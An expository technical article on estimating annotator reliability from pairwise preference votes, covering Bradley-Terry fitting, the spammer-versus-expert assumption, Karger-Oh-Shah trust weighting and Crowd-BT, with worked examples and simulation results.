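# Estimating annotator reliability from pairwise preferences: Bradley-Terry models and the spammer-versus-expert assumption

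## How pairwise votes become a ranking, and why it matters who voted

Ranking by pairwise comparison means putting items, such as chess players, search results, photographs or a chatbot's answers, in order by asking people about two of them at a time. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, give the usual reason for using this method, which is that picking the better of two items is quicker and easier than placing each one on a scale, and people make fewer errors doing it. The drawback is that the ranking has to be inferred from votes that partly contradict one another. The standard tool for this is the Bradley-Terry model.

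Annotators, the people who cast the votes, are often strangers who earn a few cents a task online. Some know the subject and take care. Others are spammers who click at random to collect the fee, so their votes carry no information about the items. The basic Bradley-Terry model treats all votes alike. Extended versions estimate each annotator's reliability along with the ranking. Many of them rely on a crude simplification called the spammer-versus-expert assumption, which is that each vote comes either from someone who can judge the items or from someone who picks at random, with nothing in between.

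### From votes to scores

The model gives each item i a hidden number, its score s_i, and higher means better. The chance that a vote goes to i over j is

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function σ applied to the score gap s_i − s_j. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 4 gives 98%. So votes are noisy even when everybody is trying, and noisiest between items of nearly equal quality.

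The mathematician Ernst Zermelo first proposed this model in a paper on chess tournaments, which some sources date to 1928 and others to 1929. To compare players who had not all met equally often, he wrote the chance that player r beats player s as u_r / (u_r + u_s), where u is a player's strength. Taking the logarithm of u as the score turns his formula into the one above. According to the statistician Glickman's *Introductory note to 1928*, the field was then mostly inactive for about 25 years, until Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the same model in 1952, perhaps without knowing of Zermelo's. Louis Thurstone's 1927 model differs only in the distribution of the random error. In *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2019) describe an annotator in either model as comparing two scores that each include random error, which follows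 a normal distribution in Thurstone's model and a skewed one, the Gumbel distribution, in Bradley and Terry's.

Fitting the model means finding the scores under which the observed votes are most probable. In practice one maximizes the logarithm of that probability, the log-likelihood:

ℓ(s) = sum over all votes of log σ(s_winner − s_loser)

With two items this is easy. If A wins 88 votes out of 100 against B, the best gap is the one at which σ equals 0.88, which is about 2. With more items, the model can also predict the results of comparisons that nobody made. Suppose A beats B in 73% of votes and B beats C in 73%. Each gap is about 1, so the gap between A and C is about 2, and the model predicts that A would beat C 88% of the time. A plain count of wins cannot do this, since an item's win rate depends on which items it was compared with.

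Zermelo also gave a method for computing the fit. It starts with any positive strengths. In each round, it adds up 1/(u_i + u_j) over all of an item's comparisons, then divides the item's number of wins by that sum to get its new strength. Han, Lu and Xu (2026) note in *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* that the likelihood rises with every round and that, if a best fit exists, the method reaches it from any starting point, though it can be slow.

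Votes can determine only the differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score leaves every difference, and therefore every probability, unchanged. So people who fit the model set the overall level by convention, usually by making the scores sum to zero.

A finite best fit exists, and is unique, exactly when each group has at least one win over the other, however one splits the items into two groups. Chen and colleagues show what goes wrong otherwise. If A and B have each beaten the other, C and D have each beaten the other, and A or B won every vote across the two pairs, then no finite fit is best. Raising the scores of A and B and lowering those of C and D by the same amount keeps the votes within each pair equally probable and makes the votes across the pairs more probable. This can be repeated forever, so the gap between the pairs grows without limit. The usual fix is to add a little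 invented data. Chen and colleagues add an imaginary item with one win and one loss against every real item, and give these extra votes a small weight.

### The same likelihood in language-model training

Developers of language models use this method to train reward models, the networks that score a model's answers during reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators see a prompt and two answers and pick one. The log-likelihood is the one above, except that a neural network computes each score from the prompt and the answer, so fitting adjusts the network's weights instead of a separate number for each item. The reward model in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), for instance, is a language model with 72 billion parameters and an added linear layer that outputs a single number, trained to maximize the Bradley-Terry likelihood of human votes. Because the network can score answers that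 were not in its training data, the votes need not link every answer to every other.

This training loss still does not account for who voted. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the absence of annotator effects among the loss's assumptions and adds that these assumptions often fail in practice.

Who voted might matter because a careless vote against a clear winner pulls on the fit about as strongly as any single vote can. During training, each vote raises the winner's score relative to the loser's with a force of 1 − σ(gap), where the gap is the winner's current score minus the loser's. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) treats this factor as a built-in focus on hard examples. If the better answer currently leads by 2, a vote for it pulls with a force of only 0.12, since the model already gave that result a high probability. A vote for the worse answer pulls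 the other way with a force of 0.88.

### What random votes do to a pooled fit

A pooled fit treats all votes alike, regardless of who cast them. If two items have a true gap of 2, an informed vote favors the better one 88% of the time. When 40% of the votes are coin flips, the better item wins 0.6 × 0.88 + 0.4 × 0.5, or about 73%, of all votes. That rate corresponds to a gap of about 1, so the pooled fit estimates only half the true gap. More data will not help, because the extra votes will include the same share of coin flips.

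The shrinkage is not the same for every pair:

| True gap | Informed votes for the better item | All votes, 40% of them coin flips | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 57% | 0.30 |
| 1 | 73% | 64% | 0.57 |
| 2 | 88% | 73% | 0.99 |
| 4 | 98% | 79% | 1.32 |

Small gaps shrink by a little over 40%, and a gap of 4 shrinks by two-thirds. When 40% of votes are coin flips, no item can win more than 80% of its votes against another, so no pair by itself can show a gap above 1.39, however large the true gap is.

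If every pair gets the same number of votes and the coin flips are spread evenly across pairs, the order stays the same, at least in expectation. Glickman recounts Zermelo's result that in such a balanced design the fitted order is the order of total wins. Coin flips pull every item's expected wins toward the same halfway mark, which doesn't change the order, but they do increase the number of votes needed. The number needed to tell a winner from a tie grows with the inverse square of the winner's margin over 50%. Here the margin has dropped from 38 points to 23, so the same confidence takes about 2.8 times as many votes. If the coin flips could be removed beforehand, it would take 1.7 times as many. The difference is a fair measure of the value of knowing who voted, even in the mildest case.

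When comparisons are unbalanced, as they usually are in real data, coin-flip votes can reorder items even if they are spread evenly across pairs. Suppose A stands 4 above D, and annotators compare them directly. B stands 3 above D, but annotators have only compared B with C and C with D, each at a gap of 1.5. If 40% of the votes on every pair are coin flips, the fitted gap between A and D is 1.32. Each gap of 1.5 shrinks to only 0.80, which puts B 1.60 above D and therefore ahead of A. The order is wrong because the single large gap shrinks by more than the two small ones combined, and collecting more votes on the same pairs would not correct it.

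Random votes do more harm when they are spread unevenly across pairs. Suppose A's true score is 2 above D's and B's is 1.5 above D's, and spammers cast 40% of the votes on A against D but none on B against D. The pooled fit puts A only 0.99 above D and B 1.5 above D, so B ranks above A because spammers voted more often on A's pair.

Systematically biased votes distort a ranking more than random ones. If 40% of the votes on a pair with a gap of 2 come from adversarial annotators, who report the opposite of what an informed person would, the fitted gap is about 0.3, and past 50% the order flips. Far fewer biased votes can flip a close pair. At a gap of 0.2, informed votes favor the better item only 55% of the time, so if one vote in ten always goes to the weaker item, the better item's share falls just below half.

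Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, tested this on 55,000 real votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two language models. They replaced some of the votes and tracked the ranks of three models among 64. When they made 10% of the votes random, one model rose from 39th to 34th, another fell from 36th to 41st and the third kept its rank. These changes look more like small-sample noise than a systematic effect, because they went in both directions and the three models together appeared in under a tenth of the data. When the replaced 10% instead all favored a chosen model, that model climbed at least four places in each of the three trials.

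### Judging annotators without an answer key

The direct way to find out which annotators to trust is to mix in gold questions, comparisons whose right answer the organizer already knows. These cost money, and often nobody knows the answers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates without known answers. They considered medical records, where several observers contribute to a patient's record, each makes errors, and the truth may never be known.

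It sounds like pulling oneself up by the bootstraps, but a small calculation shows why it works. Take questions with two possible answers and annotators who err independently of one another, each with a fixed chance p of being right. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong. Write a for twice their rate of agreement minus one. A little algebra gives

a_12 = (2p_1 − 1)(2p_2 − 1)

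A coin-flipper has 2p − 1 = 0 and so agrees with everybody half the time, while good annotators agree with one another more often. With three annotators, there are three such equations and three unknowns. Suppose the first and second agree on 74% of questions, the first and third on 58%, and the second and third on 56%. Doubling each rate and subtracting 1 gives values of a of 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the last gives (2p_1 − 1)² = 0.64, so 2p_1 − 1 is 0.8 and the first annotator is right 90% of the time. The same method gives 80% for the second and 60% for the third, without using any correct answers.

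For real data, with many annotators, missing answers and chance variation, Dawid and Skene used expectation-maximization (EM), which alternates between estimating the true answers and estimating the model's parameters. Raykar and Yu (2012) set out the steps in *Eliminating Spammers and Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*. EM starts by using the share of annotators who gave an answer as the probability that it is true. It then scores each annotator against these provisional answers and recomputes the probabilities, giving more weight to annotators who scored well. It repeats these two steps until the estimates stop changing.

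For example, three annotators might start a round with estimated accuracies of 90%, 60% and 60%. On one question, the first votes for A and the other two vote for B. If A is truly better, the chance of this pattern is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144, and if B is, it is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. If A and B were equally likely to be better before the votes, the probability that A is better is now 80%, even though the majority chose B. The method then credits the first annotator with 0.8 of a correct answer and the others with 0.2 each, and uses these credits to re-estimate their accuracies. Each round raises the likelihood or leaves it unchanged, which is why Dawid and Skene could call the method "slow but sure". It can still settle on a local maximum, so the result can depend on the starting estimates.

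In a ranking problem, the scores serve as the answer key. The model estimates an annotator's reliability by comparing their votes with the order implied by everyone's votes together, so two annotators can affect each other's reliability estimates without having seen the same pair.

In the algebra above, 0.64 also has the square root −0.8, which would make the first annotator right 10% of the time and reverse the other two as well. A crowd that is mostly right and a crowd that is mostly wrong produce the same pattern of agreement. *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems* (Karger, Oh and Shah, 2013) therefore assumes that annotators are right more often than not on average, and every method of this family needs a similar assumption. The paper also offers a way to make the assumption true by definition, by taking the right answer to be whatever most of the crowd would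 say. That definition is sensible for some tasks, but using it means accepting that the method measures closeness to a consensus. If most annotators share a misconception, their errors are no longer independent, and the few who know better will look unreliable.

### Two forms of the spammer-versus-expert assumption

As one example, Karger and colleagues study a crowd in which every annotator is either a "hammer", who answers every question correctly, or a "spammer", who guesses and has a 50% chance of being right. Annotators never change type.

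*Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer, 2026) treats each vote, rather than each annotator, as either informed or random. Annotator k makes an informed judgment with probability q_k and otherwise flips a fair coin, so someone can be careful for twenty comparisons and then lose focus. Suppose an annotator gets 75% of clear-cut comparisons right over a long session. A model that divides annotators into hammers, who are always right, and spammers, who always guess, must treat this person as a spammer on a lucky run, because a hammer would make no errors. The per-vote model treats them as someone who paid attention half the time, and their votes still contribute to the ranking.

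The two models also define an expert differently. A hammer is never wrong, so one mistake on a gold question proves that an annotator is a spammer. In the model of Aczel and colleagues, an informed vote follows Bradley-Terry, so it goes to the worse item 45% of the time at a gap of 0.2 but only 2% of the time at a gap of 4. An error is therefore stronger evidence of an uninformed vote when the gap is larger. If an annotator who is informed 60% of the time votes for the worse item, the chance that the vote was informed drops from 60% to 57% at a gap of 0.2, and to 5% at a gap of 4.

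In both models, a spammer picks either item with equal probability, which is a narrower definition than necessary. Raykar and Yu define a spammer as anyone whose answers are independent of the truth, which includes an annotator who always picks the item on the left. Adversarial annotators fit neither model, because their votes are informative but tend to be the opposite of the truth. Chen and colleagues allow for them by letting an annotator report the reverse of a Bradley-Terry judgment with some probability. In *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) instead multiply the score gap by a number for each annotator, which is zero for someone who picks at random and negative for someone who tends to pick the worse item.

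## The spammer-hammer crowd: what the all-or-nothing assumption makes provable

The division of annotators into hammers, who are always right, and spammers, who guess, goes back to a 2011 conference paper, *Iterative Learning for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems* by Karger, Oh and Shah. In their longer 2013 paper, they study how many answers per question are needed to reach a given accuracy.

Their model covers yes/no questions, not rankings. A comparison can be one ("Is A better than B?"), but the model treats every question separately. It doesn't give items scores, so votes for A over B and for B over C don't help it decide between A and C. Each annotator has a fixed probability p of answering any question correctly, where p is 1 for a hammer and 1/2 for a spammer. Each question goes to l annotators and each annotator answers r questions, with the assignments drawn at random before any answers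 arrive. Every answer costs the same, so the price per question is proportional to l.

### One number for a whole crowd

In this theory, the cost depends on the crowd only through its collective quality Q, the average of (2p − 1)² over all annotators. A hammer contributes 1 and a spammer 0, so in a spammer-hammer crowd Q is the share of hammers.

Very different crowds can have the same Q. If everyone has the same p, then (2p − 1)² = 0.3 gives 2p − 1 = 0.548, so p is 0.774. A crowd with no hammers or spammers, in which everyone is right 77.4% of the time, therefore has the same Q as the spammer-hammer crowd. Karger and colleagues prove their error bound for crowds in general, and for given l and r it depends only on Q, so it is the same for both.

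Average accuracy would be a poor substitute for Q. The first crowd gets only 65% of its answers right, against 77.4% for the second, but some of its members are never wrong, and they make up for the difference if one can find them.

### Weighing answers by trust

The algorithm codes the two possible answers as +1 and −1 and gives every annotator a trust weight, which starts as a random number averaging 1. Then it alternates between two steps:

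1. For each question, add up the answers, each multiplied by the trust weight of the person who gave it. The sign of the total is the current best answer, and its size measures how strong the evidence is.
2. For each annotator, multiply each of their answers by that question's total and add up the results. The sum is their new trust weight.

After a number of rounds, the sign of each question's total is its final answer. When the algorithm checks whether an annotator agreed with the others on a question, it leaves out that annotator's own answer, and it bases their weight on a question only on their other questions. Otherwise annotators would gain trust by agreeing with themselves.

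Suppose each question has five annotators, all weights start at exactly 1, and we want one annotator's weight on her fifth question. On the first of her other four questions, all four colleagues agreed with her, which adds 4. On the second and third, three agreed and one disagreed, which adds 2 each time. On the fourth, one agreed and three disagreed, which subtracts 2. Her new weight is the total, 6. A spammer agrees with the others about as often as not, so the gains and losses cancel on average. An annotator who usually contradicts the others gets a negative weight, which reverses their answers and makes them useful. This is why an annotator who is always wrong contributes as much to Q as a hammer does.

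Unlike EM, the algorithm of Karger and colleagues reaches the same solution from almost any random start, because it essentially computes the leading singular vector of the table of answers, a standard calculation in linear algebra. They also show that it is a special case of belief propagation, a general method for inference on networks, in which each annotator is assumed to be always right or always wrong, with equal probability. That assumption leaves out spammers, yet the algorithm still performs near-optimally when the crowd is full of them.

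### What a given accuracy costs

To find the least one could pay, Karger and colleagues imagine an organizer who knows exactly who the hammers are. This organizer has to guess only when a question has reached no hammer at all. The chance of that is (1 − Q)^l, and half the guesses are wrong, so the error rate is

½ (1 − Q)^l

To reach an error rate of 1%, this organizer needs 11 answers per question if 30% of the crowd are hammers, and 38 if 10% are. When Q is small, the number grows roughly as (1/Q) log(1/error). The algorithm starts with no information about any annotator, but the number of answers it needs grows in the same way, as long as there are enough questions and each annotator answers at least 1 + 1/Q of them. In this sense, about (1/Q) log(1/error) answers per question are both necessary and sufficient.

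The word "about" covers a large constant. The proven guarantee requires (32/Q) log(2/error) answers per question, which for Q = 0.3 and an error rate of 1% comes to 565, some fifty times the minimum. The algorithm does much better in practice. At 30 answers per question, the corresponding bound on the error is still above 100%, and so uninformative, but in a simulation with 1,000 questions and Q = 0.3, the error fell exponentially as the number of answers per question rose to 30. The theorem is therefore useful for estimating how costs grow as a crowd gets worse, but not for setting a budget.

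Majority voting, which gives everyone the same weight, needs on the order of (1/Q²) log(1/error) answers per question in the worst case. For a 1% error rate, that means nearly 60 answers per question in the crowd with 30% hammers and about 540 with 10% hammers. Cutting Q to a third of its value therefore multiplies the number of answers needed by about nine, compared with about three and a half for an organizer who knows which workers are hammers.

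The penalty depends on the crowd. If everyone is right 77.4% of the time, equal weights are correct, and a majority vote reaches 1% error with 15 answers. Spammer-hammer crowds are the opposite extreme because they have the lowest average accuracy of all crowds with the same Q and nobody worse than chance. Majority voting therefore does worst on them, and learning whom to trust helps most.

An organizer rarely knows Q in advance, but Karger and colleagues describe a procedure that doesn't require it. The organizer first assumes that Q is 1/2, runs the whole exercise twice on the same questions, and compares the two sets of results. If they agree on nearly every question, the organizer stops; otherwise, the organizer halves the assumed Q and tries again. This multiplies the cost by a constant but does not change how it grows.

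Mixing gold questions in with the others does not change the growth either, because the minimum above already assumes perfect knowledge of who is reliable. Mixing them in can still lower the constant. Using gold questions as an entrance test helps more, because it keeps spammers out and so raises Q. By the same reasoning, the better crowd to hire is the one with the lower price per answer divided by Q. A crowd with Q = 0.3 at three cents an answer is a better buy than one with Q = 0.1 at two cents.

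### When there is too little to learn from

Trust weights come from an annotator's other answers, so the method needs enough of them. Karger and colleagues found that their algorithm improves on majority voting only above a threshold:

(l − 1)(r − 1)Q² > 1

The condition above comes from comparing how fast signal and noise grow. In each full round, a question's total draws on about (l − 1)(r − 1) pieces of second-hand evidence, since each of the other annotators has answered r − 1 other questions. An annotator's reliability affects both the weight they receive and their answer to the question at hand, which is why Q contains a square. The signal therefore grows by a factor of (l − 1)(r − 1)Q per round. Random errors partly cancel, so the noise grows only by the square root of (l − 1)(r − 1). The signal outgrows the noise if the first factor is larger than the second, and squaring both gives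 the condition. Below the threshold, further rounds make the answers worse, so it is best to stop after the first, which is essentially a majority vote.

If Q = 0.3, the left-hand side with l = 5 and r = 3 is 4 × 2 × 0.09 = 0.72, which is below the threshold. With l = 5 and r = 5, it is 4 × 4 × 0.09 = 1.44, which is above it. Both designs use five answers per question, but the second has fewer people answering more questions each.

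In simulations with Q = 0.3 and l equal to r, the threshold is 4.3 answers per question, and the algorithm overtook majority voting at 5. Karger and colleagues also had 28 annotators on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, answer 50 questions about which of two colors was closer to a third. They estimated Q at about 0.175, which puts the threshold at around five, but the algorithm did not overtake majority voting until around eight.

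In *Optimal Inference in Crowdsourced Classification via Belief Propagation*, Ok, Oh and colleagues (2016) note that the evidence for the threshold consists of experiments and a non-rigorous argument. They also show that one need not choose between majority voting and the algorithm of Karger and colleagues. With very many questions, belief propagation does at least as well as both, above and below the threshold, if it uses the crowd's true distribution of reliabilities. That distribution is usually unknown, but a version that estimates it from the votes came close to the best possible error rate in their tests. When each annotator answers only one question, there is nothing to learn about their reliability, and majority voting is optimal.

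### Deciding as the answers come in

Karger and colleagues prove that, for the worst crowd with a given Q, sending doubtful questions to more people as the answers arrive scales no better than fixing all the assignments in advance. Either way, the number of answers needed per question scales as (1/Q) log(1/error). The proof assumes that annotators do one batch and leave, so the organizer cannot give more work to those who turned out to be good. The result does not apply where an organizer can keep a pool of known annotators.

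The pure spammer-hammer crowd is an exception even with fleeting annotators. Suppose a requester splits 10,000 questions into 100 sets of 100 and gives the first set to one new annotator after another until two of them return identical answers to all 100. The requester accepts those answers and moves on to the next set. Two spammers would match by chance with a probability of one in 2^100, so a match almost certainly means two hammers. Finding them takes 2/Q annotators on average, or 6.7 when Q is 0.3. With a budget of seven answers per question, the error rate goes to zero as the number of questions grows, whereas any scheme with fixed assignments gets at least 4% of the questions wrong with the same budget.

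This trick works only if hammers are perfect. Two annotators who are each right 99% of the time would give identical answers to a set of 100 questions only about 14% of the time, and to a set of 1,000 almost never. In a crowd without perfect annotators, the scheme's error rate approaches that of coin flipping as the sets get larger.

The general result against adaptive schemes also depends on the idealized assumption that all questions are equally hard. Khetan and Oh (2016), in *Achieving Budget-optimality with Adaptive Schemes in Crowdsourcing*, allow for ambiguous questions that even a perfect annotator can misread. Suppose half the questions are clear, and on the other half a perfect annotator gives the right answer only 75% of the time. By their formula, fixed assignments then need about 1.6 times as many answers as adaptive ones, ignoring constant factors. A fixed scheme has to collect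 as many answers for every question as the hardest ones need, while an adaptive scheme can stop early on the easy ones.

### The mirror problem

As in the calculation with three annotators, the votes alone cannot show whether a crowd is mostly right or mostly wrong. Reversing every correct answer and replacing each annotator's p with 1 − p fits the data equally well, however many answers one collects. Q doesn't distinguish the two cases either, because squaring removes the sign, so a crowd that is always wrong has Q = 1, just like a crowd of hammers. In a ranking, the same reversal turns the list upside down and treats every good annotator as adversarial.

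The algorithm of Karger and colleagues relies on their assumption that the average p is above one half, and so starts with trust weights that are positive on average. The assumption still allows many adversarial annotators. If 60% of a crowd were always right and 40% always wrong, the votes would split the annotators into two camps, and the algorithm would adopt the answers of the larger one. If the proportions were swapped, it would get every answer wrong, and no one could detect this from the votes alone. A strict spammer-hammer model avoids the problem without any further condition. It has no annotators with p below one half, so replacing each p with 1 − p would produce a crowd that the model rules out.

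Outside knowledge can serve the same purpose. Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues (2024) mention in *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* that knowing of one annotator who is right more often than not is enough. *A Permutation-based Model for Crowd Labeling* by Shah, Balakrishnan and Wainwright (2016) makes the stronger assumption that no annotator does worse than chance on any question. It cites studies in which annotators on crowdsourcing platforms were at worst random. Ok and colleagues, however, count people who deliberately give wrong answers among the problems of real platforms. The condition on the average is safer because it holds even when some annotators are adversarial, unless they outweigh the good ones.

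### Outside the assumptions

On real data, the algorithm has a mixed record. Ibrahim and colleagues compare error rates on three collections of answers from Mechanical Turk:

| Data | Majority voting | Algorithm of Karger and colleagues | EM of Dawid and Skene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bluebird (108 questions, 39 annotators) | 21.3% | 11.1% | 12.0% |
| Recognizing Textual Entailment (800 questions, 164 annotators) | 10.3% | 39.8% | 7.3% |
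| Text Retrieval Conference (19,033 questions, 762 annotators) | 34.9% | 52.0% | 30.0% |

The algorithm halves the error of majority voting on the first collection but does worse than random guessing on the third. EM beats majority voting on all three. One likely reason is that the theory assumes random batches of equal size, while people on Mechanical Turk usually choose how many questions to answer. The algorithm adds up agreements instead of averaging them, so those who answer the most questions can gain the most weight. Too few answers per question may also contribute. Ok and colleagues blame the threshold for the algorithm's poor results on a different collection, in which annotators judged the order of two events in a text.

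The assumption that annotators err independently can also fail, for instance when they have had similar training, as Ibrahim and colleagues point out. In a simulation with 80 annotators in four groups whose members tended to answer alike, methods that first identified the groups were more accurate than the same methods without that step.

Giving each annotator a single p is a further simplification, because a person's accuracy can vary by topic. Zhang, Ma and Sugiyama (2018), in *Bandit-Based Task Assignment for Heterogeneous Crowdsourcing*, give the example of somebody who knows the names of sports teams but not cosmetics brands. The model also needs every question to have one right answer, yet Karger and colleagues describe their own example, whether an image is suitable for children, as highly subjective.

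For rankings, the most troublesome assumption is that all questions are equally difficult. Shah and colleagues object that some questions are too hard for anyone in the crowd, so the answers are close to random. They let the chance of a right answer vary with both the annotator and the question, and require only that the order of annotators by ability is the same for every question and the order of questions by difficulty is the same for every annotator. They prove that this looser model raises the number of answers needed by at most a logarithmic factor, though they know of no fast way to compute the estimate that achieves this. Pairwise comparisons do vary in difficulty, since under the Bradley-Terry model even careful annotators often pick the worse item of a close pair. A careful annotator who happens to receive mostly close pairs will therefore look little better than a spammer.

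## Crowd-BT: ranking texts by reading difficulty

Even a reliable annotator will make many mistakes if most of the pairs they get are close. To allow for this, a method has to estimate the difficulty of the pairs and the reliability of the annotators together. Chen and colleagues did so in 2013 with Crowd-BT, a Bradley-Terry model with an added reliability parameter for each annotator. They used it to rank 491 texts by reading difficulty.

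### A judgment or its reverse

The model treats each vote as the result of two steps. First, a Bradley-Terry comparison produces a judgment, in which i beats j with probability σ(s_i − s_j). Then annotator k reports that judgment with probability η_k and reports the opposite otherwise. A vote for i can therefore come about in two ways. Either i won and the annotator reported it faithfully, or j won and the annotator reversed it. Adding the two gives the reversal mixture:

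P(k votes for i over j) = η_k σ(s_i − s_j) + (1 − η_k) σ(s_j − s_i)

Since the two values of σ add up to 1, this is the same as

2P − 1 = (2η_k − 1)(2σ(s_i − s_j) − 1)

which is the earlier formula for the agreement of two annotators, with the Bradley-Terry judgment in the place of one of them. The factor 2η_k − 1 determines how much of the judgment gets through. At η = 1 the factor is 1, and the annotator follows Bradley-Terry exactly. Chen and colleagues call such an annotator perfect, though even a perfect annotator often picks the worse item of a close pair. At η = 0.5 the factor is 0 and the chance is 50% for every pair, as with a spammer. At η = 0 the factor is −1, and the annotator is adversarial and always reports the reverse.

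A spammer's vote adds log 0.5 to the log-likelihood whatever the scores are, so it has no influence on the fitted scores. When an annotator with η = 0 votes for i over j, the vote adds log σ(s_j − s_i), which is exactly what a perfect annotator's vote for j would add, so the method counts it as a full vote for j.

For annotators in between, the model discounts surprising votes the most. If d is the winner's score minus the loser's, a vote pulls the two scores apart with a force of

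(2η_k − 1) σ(d) σ(−d) / P

For a perfect annotator, this reduces to the 1 − σ(d) of the pooled fit, so a vote for the worse item at a gap of 2 has a pull of 0.88. At η = 0.8, the pull of the same vote falls to 0.23, because the model attributes it largely to a reversal. The pull of a vote for the better item falls only from 0.12 to 0.09.

As in the model of Aczel and colleagues, an error counts more against an annotator when the gap between the two items' scores is larger. At a gap of 4, a single vote for the worse item multiplies the odds that the annotator is a spammer rather than a perfect annotator by about 28, while at a gap of 0.2 it hardly changes them. An annotator who happens to be assigned close pairs is therefore rated only slightly less reliable for getting them wrong.

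The model assumes that each annotator reverses judgments at the same rate on every pair. Someone with η = 0.8 gets at least 20% of even the most obvious comparisons wrong, which fits a person whose attention lapses better than one who only struggles with fine distinctions. Jin and colleagues object that reversals are not part of the Bradley-Terry model, in which errors come from misjudging the items' scores. They add that the reversal mixture is hard to extend to rankings of three or more items.

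### Fitting scores and reliabilities together

To keep the scores finite, Crowd-BT uses the imaginary item described earlier. This item has a fixed score s_0, and its win and loss against each real item count as votes by a perfect annotator, with a weight of λ. Crowd-BT therefore maximizes

sum over all votes of log P + λ × sum over all items of [log σ(s_0 − s_i) + log σ(s_i − s_0)]

The term in brackets is largest when s_i equals s_0, so it pulls each score toward s_0. The pull grows with distance from s_0 but never exceeds λ, and even a weak pull keeps a score from rising without limit. Fixing s_0 also sets the overall level of the scores, so they no longer have to sum to zero.

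The fit alternates between adjusting the scores with every η fixed and adjusting each η between 0 and 1 with the scores fixed. Neither step lowers the total, but the total is not a concave function of the scores and reliabilities. It can have several peaks, and the starting point determines which one the procedure climbs.

Two of those peaks are always equally high because of the mirror problem. Reflecting every score around s_0 and replacing each η with 1 − η leaves every term unchanged, including those for the imaginary item, since it has a win and a loss against every text. Whether the procedure finds the right order or its reverse therefore depends only on the starting point.

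Chen and colleagues suggest starting with η = 1 for all annotators. The first step is then a pooled fit, which has a single peak, and annotators who contradict the resulting order lose influence in the next step. This works if the pooled order runs at least roughly in the right direction. For crowds where it may not, they recommend asking each annotator a few gold questions and starting that annotator's η at the share answered correctly.

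### Simulated crowds, from good to mostly adversarial

Chen and colleagues tested both starting points on simulated votes. They took 100 items, drew 400 pairs at random and had 10 of 100 simulated annotators vote on each pair, for 4,000 votes in all. Accuracy is the share of item pairs that the fitted scores put in the right order, so a random order gets about 0.5.

| Average η in the crowd | Pooled fit | Crowd-BT, starting from "all perfect" | Crowd-BT, starting from five gold questions |
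|---|---|---|---|
| 0.909 | 0.882 | 0.899 | 0.899 |
| 0.833 | 0.890 | 0.918 | 0.917 |
| 0.667 | 0.800 | 0.869 | 0.869 |
| 0.500 | 0.542 | 0.849 | 0.850 |
| 0.333 | 0.171 | 0.109 | 0.897 |
| 0.167 | 0.144 | 0.122 | 0.878 |

The average η in this simulation is 0.5, the same as in a crowd of pure spammers, but about 22% of annotators have an η above 0.7 and as many have one below 0.3. The crowd's collective quality Q is 0.2, compared with 0 for pure spammers. In the pooled fit, the good votes and the reversed ones nearly cancel out, and accuracy is 0.542. Crowd-BT distinguishes the two kinds of annotator and reaches 0.849.

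The "all perfect" start probably needed some luck in that case. The pooled fit was very slightly closer to the correct order than to its reverse, and Crowd-BT built on it. With an average of exactly 0.5, another draw of annotators could just as easily have put the pooled fit closer to the reverse order, and Crowd-BT would then have scored near 0.15.

This happened at an average of 0.333. The pooled fit has an accuracy of 0.171, so its order is mostly upside down. Starting from that fit, Crowd-BT treats the adversarial annotators as reliable, reverses the votes of the good ones and falls to 0.109. With gold questions it gets 0.897. The two Crowd-BT rankings are essentially the same, except that one is reversed. Turning the 0.109 ranking upside down would give 0.891, and in the last row the two accuracies add up to exactly 1.

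Five gold questions per annotator can give only six different starting values, so they measure reliability very roughly. But the starting values only need to put the search on the right side, and the votes then refine the estimates. A crowd of 100 would have to give 500 extra answers. Chen and colleagues also mention a substitute that needs no extra answers, which is to treat a pair as a gold question if more than 10 annotators voted on it and at least 90% of them agreed. This would fail in the crowds that need gold questions, because most of their members agree on the wrong answer.

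The simulated votes are simpler than the model because an annotator votes for the better item with probability η whatever the score gap, so close pairs are no harder than others. Crowd-BT's advantage doesn't depend on this simplification. Jin and colleagues simulated nine annotators whose error rates rose on close pairs and made three of them adversarial. In one setting, Kendall's tau was 0.44 for the pooled fit and 0.85 for Crowd-BT.

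How the votes are distributed across pairs matters about as much as who casts them. In a second simulation, with an average η of 0.667, Chen and colleagues kept the total at 4,000 votes and varied the number of pairs. At the best of three values of λ, the weight on the imaginary item, Crowd-BT scored 0.955 with one vote on each of 4,000 pairs, 0.894 with 10 votes on each of 400, and 0.810 with 20 votes on each of 200. Judging annotators doesn't require repeated votes on a pair, since the scores already link each vote to all the others. The lightest weight (λ = 0.1) worked best with 4,000 pairs and the heaviest (λ = 1) with 200, because the imaginary item has more to connect when comparisons are sparse.

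The first simulation also included the middle design, with 10 votes on each of 400 pairs. With the same crowd average and λ, Crowd-BT's accuracy was 0.869 in that simulation and 0.894 in this one, so differences of two or three points between separate simulations may be chance.

### The reading test

Chen and colleagues tested Crowd-BT on 491 texts with known reading levels from 1 to 12, based on American school grades. On the crowdsourcing platform CrowdFlower, 624 annotators in the United States and Canada saw passages from two randomly chosen texts and picked the one that was harder to read and understand. Each annotator could cast at most 40 votes, so a few prolific people could not dominate. They cast 12,728 votes in total, about 20 per annotator and 52 per text.

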